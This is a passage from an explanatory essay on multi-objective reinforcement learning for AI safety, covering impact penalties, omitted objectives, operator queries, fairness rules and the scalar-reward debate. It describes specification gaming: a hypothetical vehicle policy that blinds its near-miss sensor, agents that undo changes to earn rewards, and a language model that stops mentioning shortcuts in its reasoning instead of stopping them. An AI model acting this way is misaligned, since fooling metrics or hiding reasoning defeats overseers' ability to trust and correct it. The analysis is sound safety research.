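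Another experiment shows a failure that no choice of weights can fix. An agent earns 0.1 food and loses 0.09 drink for each step on a food tile, and earns 0.02 drink and loses 0.018 food for each step on a drink tile. Under any fixed weights, at least one tile is worth staying on, and moving between them slightly reduces the reward, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum settles on one. After 5,000 steps on the food tile, it would have lost 450 units of drink. Taking five steps of drinking for each step of eating would increase both totals. The soft maximin agent, which kept track of its past rewards, moved between the tiles.

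All of these worlds are tiny. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) point out in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* that the results on low-impact agents cover only discrete states and actions, although the algorithms could in theory handle continuous ones.

### When the safety objective causes harm

An impact penalty is itself a reward, and an agent may maximise it in ways nobody intended. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested such a penalty in a game whose patterns partly change at random. The penalty made the agent less safe by one measure, because the agent destroyed newly formed patterns to bring the world closer to its original state. The penalty also nearly always lowered performance on the main task.

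*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that penalizing an agent for changes from the starting state gives it a reason to interfere with other agents and with natural processes. Comparing the world instead with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have stayed there without the agent.

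Only the agent changes anything in the bottle, box and door tasks, so those experiments could not reveal this kind of interference. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that impact penalties look promising for some side effects but that important problems remain unsolved.

Any other safety metric can fail too. Suppose the delivery vehicle had a fourth policy, D, which drives as dangerously as A but blinds the sensor that records near misses. Its true value is (10, 0), but its measured value is (10, 10), so D appears to dominate A, B and C. A weighted sum, a threshold, a minimum and soft maximin would all select it, because each rule prefers a policy that is better on every measured objective.

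A second, independent safety sensor would help if the designer chose a suitable rule for combining the scores. Suppose D fools the first sensor but not the second, and so measures (10, 10, 0), while B measures (4, 4, 4) and C measures (0, 10, 10). An equally weighted sum ties D with C for the highest score, but taking the minimum gives D a score of 0 and selects B. Smith and colleagues hope for this effect when they propose that each objective should act as a safety objective against all the others. The effect depends on the metrics failing separately, which their experiments did not test.

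Smith and colleagues list further problems with their own proposal. The number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially with the number of objectives, which may make behaviour harder to predict. Someone has to put all the objectives on comparable scales. When objectives conflict strongly, an agent might also gain by switching one of them off.

### Objectives that nobody included

Even perfectly accurate metrics leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what can follow. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. Each attribute has a minimum, and the attributes compete for limited resources:

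C(s₁, s₂, …, s_L) ≤ 0

Here s₁ to s_L are the levels of the attributes, and C increases with each of them. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The theorem is that if the agent keeps increasing its reward until the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum.

If an attribute omitted from the reward were still above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the agent could reduce that attribute without lowering its reward and use the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes.

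Suppose speed, safety and quiet share 12 units of effort, none can fall below 0, and the residents' true utility is the product of the three. An even split of (4, 4, 4) gives a utility of 64. An agent that maximises speed times safety chooses (6, 6, 0), which gives 0. Adding safety to a reward for speed alone protects safety but not quiet. Keeping speed and safety as two separate rewards doesn't protect quiet either, because any rule that increases with both still puts no effort into quiet.

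The result holds only if the objectives compete for resources. If driving slowly also makes the vehicle quieter, a high weight on safety protects the residents' sleep by accident. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that stops improving an objective at a threshold. If speed and safety each had to reach only 4, the agent would have no reason to take the last 4 units from quiet, but it would also have no reason to preserve them.

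Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to use a reward that takes the whole state into account, and impact penalties are an attempt at this. The other is to have a person keep updating the reward, which is close to what Vamplew and colleagues propose for agents already in use.

### Asking people when the trade-off is unclear

An agent that keeps its objectives separate can calculate whether a disagreement about weights would change its decision. Suppose the delivery vehicle's operator gives speed a weight of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. Policies A and C each score 7 under one weight and 3 under the other, for an average of 5. Asking the operator first guarantees 7, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 2 points. If the weight were either 0.6 or 0.8, A would be best in both cases and the vehicle would not need to ask.

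If the designer had instead given the vehicle a single reward with a weight of 0.5, A and C would tie at 5, and the vehicle could not tell from that score that asking a question could be worth 2 points.

However, the ability to ask comes from uncertainty about the weights, and an agent can be uncertain without a vector reward. In inverse reward design, the robot considers many possible scalar rewards and acts cautiously where they conflict. An agent with separate objectives and fixed, certain weights would never ask. The example of the runaway parrot in the factory, from the section on contexts, also shows that there may be no time to ask.

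In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues concede that human oversight may fail against a superintelligent system, which could deceive its overseers or act for reasons too complex to follow. They still expect a multi-objective system to be more transparent than a scalar one.

### Explanations in terms of objectives

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley give an example of how separate rewards can help an agent explain its choices. A robot might explain that it went left because this halved the risk of hitting a person and took only a few seconds longer than going right. An agent that received only the combined reward could not work out the separate effects on time and risk from it.

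Keeping objectives separate has advantages however the agent combines them. One reader of the post by Smith and colleagues objected that an agent that calculates a vector V and applies a rule S to it is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective S(V). But the reader also said that, unlike a single objective, this approach lets people inspect V and change S while the agent runs. Smith and colleagues answered that their agents learn about each objective separately and combine the values only when choosing an action.

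An explanation of this kind is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. The robot may be wrong about the risk, and it can't mention a harm that none of its objectives measures. Training can also make the evidence that people rely on less reliable. If a developer penalises a language model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. A fall in mentions therefore doesn't show that the model is taking fewer shortcuts.

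The same could happen to any safety metric, because adding a penalty as another objective gives the agent a reason to lower the measured value, whether or not its behaviour improves. A designer may therefore do better to measure some things without including them in the reward.

### Revising the trade-off in use

In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent first learns a set of policies for different trade-offs. An overseer selects one, the agent runs it, and the overseer reviews the results after an incident or at regular intervals. The overseer can then choose another policy without retraining the agent, or add a missing objective.

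A 2023 system by Harland and colleagues applies the idea to a single user. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), the agent watches the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its model of what the user wants and switches to a policy that fits the revised model.

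Switching policies is quick only if the agent has already learned about the objective that now matters. If residents complain about noise that nobody measured, the existing set contains no policy chosen for being quiet. Deschamps and colleagues knew of no work on reward vectors that gain objectives during use. Chen and colleagues have since added objectives to a trained simulated robot without retraining it, but only in one experiment.

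The weights must also have the effect their labels suggest. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the game Snake, raising the weight on one objective tended to reduce the return on that objective. In such a system, an overseer who raised a safety weight after an accident could make the system less safe. Weights that work as intended also carry a risk, because anyone who gains access to them can lower the safety weight as easily as raise it.

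### Who should set the weights?

With a single reward, an engineer usually decides how to trade off the objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that engineers are seldom experts in ethics or law and may not be responsible for the system once it is in use. If training produces a set of policies instead, someone else can choose among them. Deschamps and colleagues observe that with most methods, users must then find the right policy or utility function by themselves, which is hard when there are more than three objectives and no simple way to plot the Pareto front.

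The user is also not always the right person to choose the trade-off between rewards. A customer who wants a parcel quickly does not bear the risk that a fast vehicle poses to a cyclist. Deschamps and colleagues argue that agents should also follow norms such as traffic law, whatever their users prefer. In practice, the law could set a minimum level of safety, and the operator could choose among the policies that meet it.

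Separate objectives can also represent people who disagree. The 2024 paper by Vamplew, Foale and colleagues distinguishes having an objective for each value, such as freedom or environmental impact, from having one for each person or group. With one reward per person, the designer can combine the rewards using a fairness rule, such as the Gini function described earlier or Nash social welfare, which is the geometric mean of the individual utilities.

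Suppose one option gives two people utilities of (4, 4) and another gives them (1, 10). The second option has the larger sum, 11 to 8, but the first has the larger product, 16 to 10. If a different scale made the first person's utilities ten times as large, the first option would have the larger sum, 44 to 20, and would still have the larger product, 160 to 100. Choosing by the sum gives more influence to whoever has the larger numbers, and choosing by the product, known as Nash welfare, avoids this.

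One scalar reward trained on everyone's pooled judgements may completely hide a minority's preferences. If 70% of users want brief answers and 30% want detailed ones, the reward may favour brief answers for everybody. A separate reward for each group keeps the disagreement visible. But for a personal assistant, a single reward that depends on the user would serve both groups just as well. The case for separate rewards is stronger when one decision binds everyone, as with a bus route or a city's traffic lights, because people can then see who loses under each option. They still have to agree on a rule for choosing, and a vote among policies has the usual weaknesses of voting.

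Researchers have applied several of these ideas to language models. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues list systems that trade off helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and one that adjusts answers across 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety. Developers can therefore train language models on separate rewards and adjust the balance, but this does not establish whether the resulting models are safer than one trained on a well-chosen single reward. Most multi-objective methods also handle only two to four objectives efficiently, according to the same paper. One well-known theory of human values has ten values, and treating the interests of each resident of a city as a separate objective would require far more.

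### The best case for a single reward

A defender of scalar rewards can argue from the experiments on low-impact agents that the solution is to write a better reward. The agents went wrong because their reward left out the broken bottles and open doors, and adding a penalty with a large enough weight fixed the problem. The researchers judged success by one hidden number that already combined the task with the harm, so an agent trained on that number would have had the right goal from the start.

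The defender of a single reward can also accept nearly all the safety proposals. Engineers who add up several metrics can record each one before adding it, and can train separate predictors to explain the agent's choices. They can keep several candidate rewards and have the agent ask when these conflict. They can also revise the reward after an accident and include human feedback for goals that are hard to define. They have to retrain the agent now and then, but their algorithms are simpler and need less computation. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley themselves acknowledge that multi-objective methods generally need more computation and that researchers have spent much less time optimising them.

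This is a strong answer to the claim that scalar rewards are unsafe in themselves, but a weaker defence of Silver and colleagues' decision to set multi-objective learning aside, because an engineer who records the metrics, doubts the weights and revises them later is using several objectives throughout. Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, two of the four researchers who wrote *Reward is enough*, also helped Abel and colleagues prove in the same year that no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

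Retraining also takes time, and meanwhile the agent must either stop or keep running with an outdated reward. In the Minecart tests by Abels and colleagues, the agent that learned a separate estimate for each objective adapted better when prices kept changing than the one with a single combined estimate. If the weights concern safety, a slower adjustment means the agent spends longer behaving in a way that people have already decided is too dangerous.
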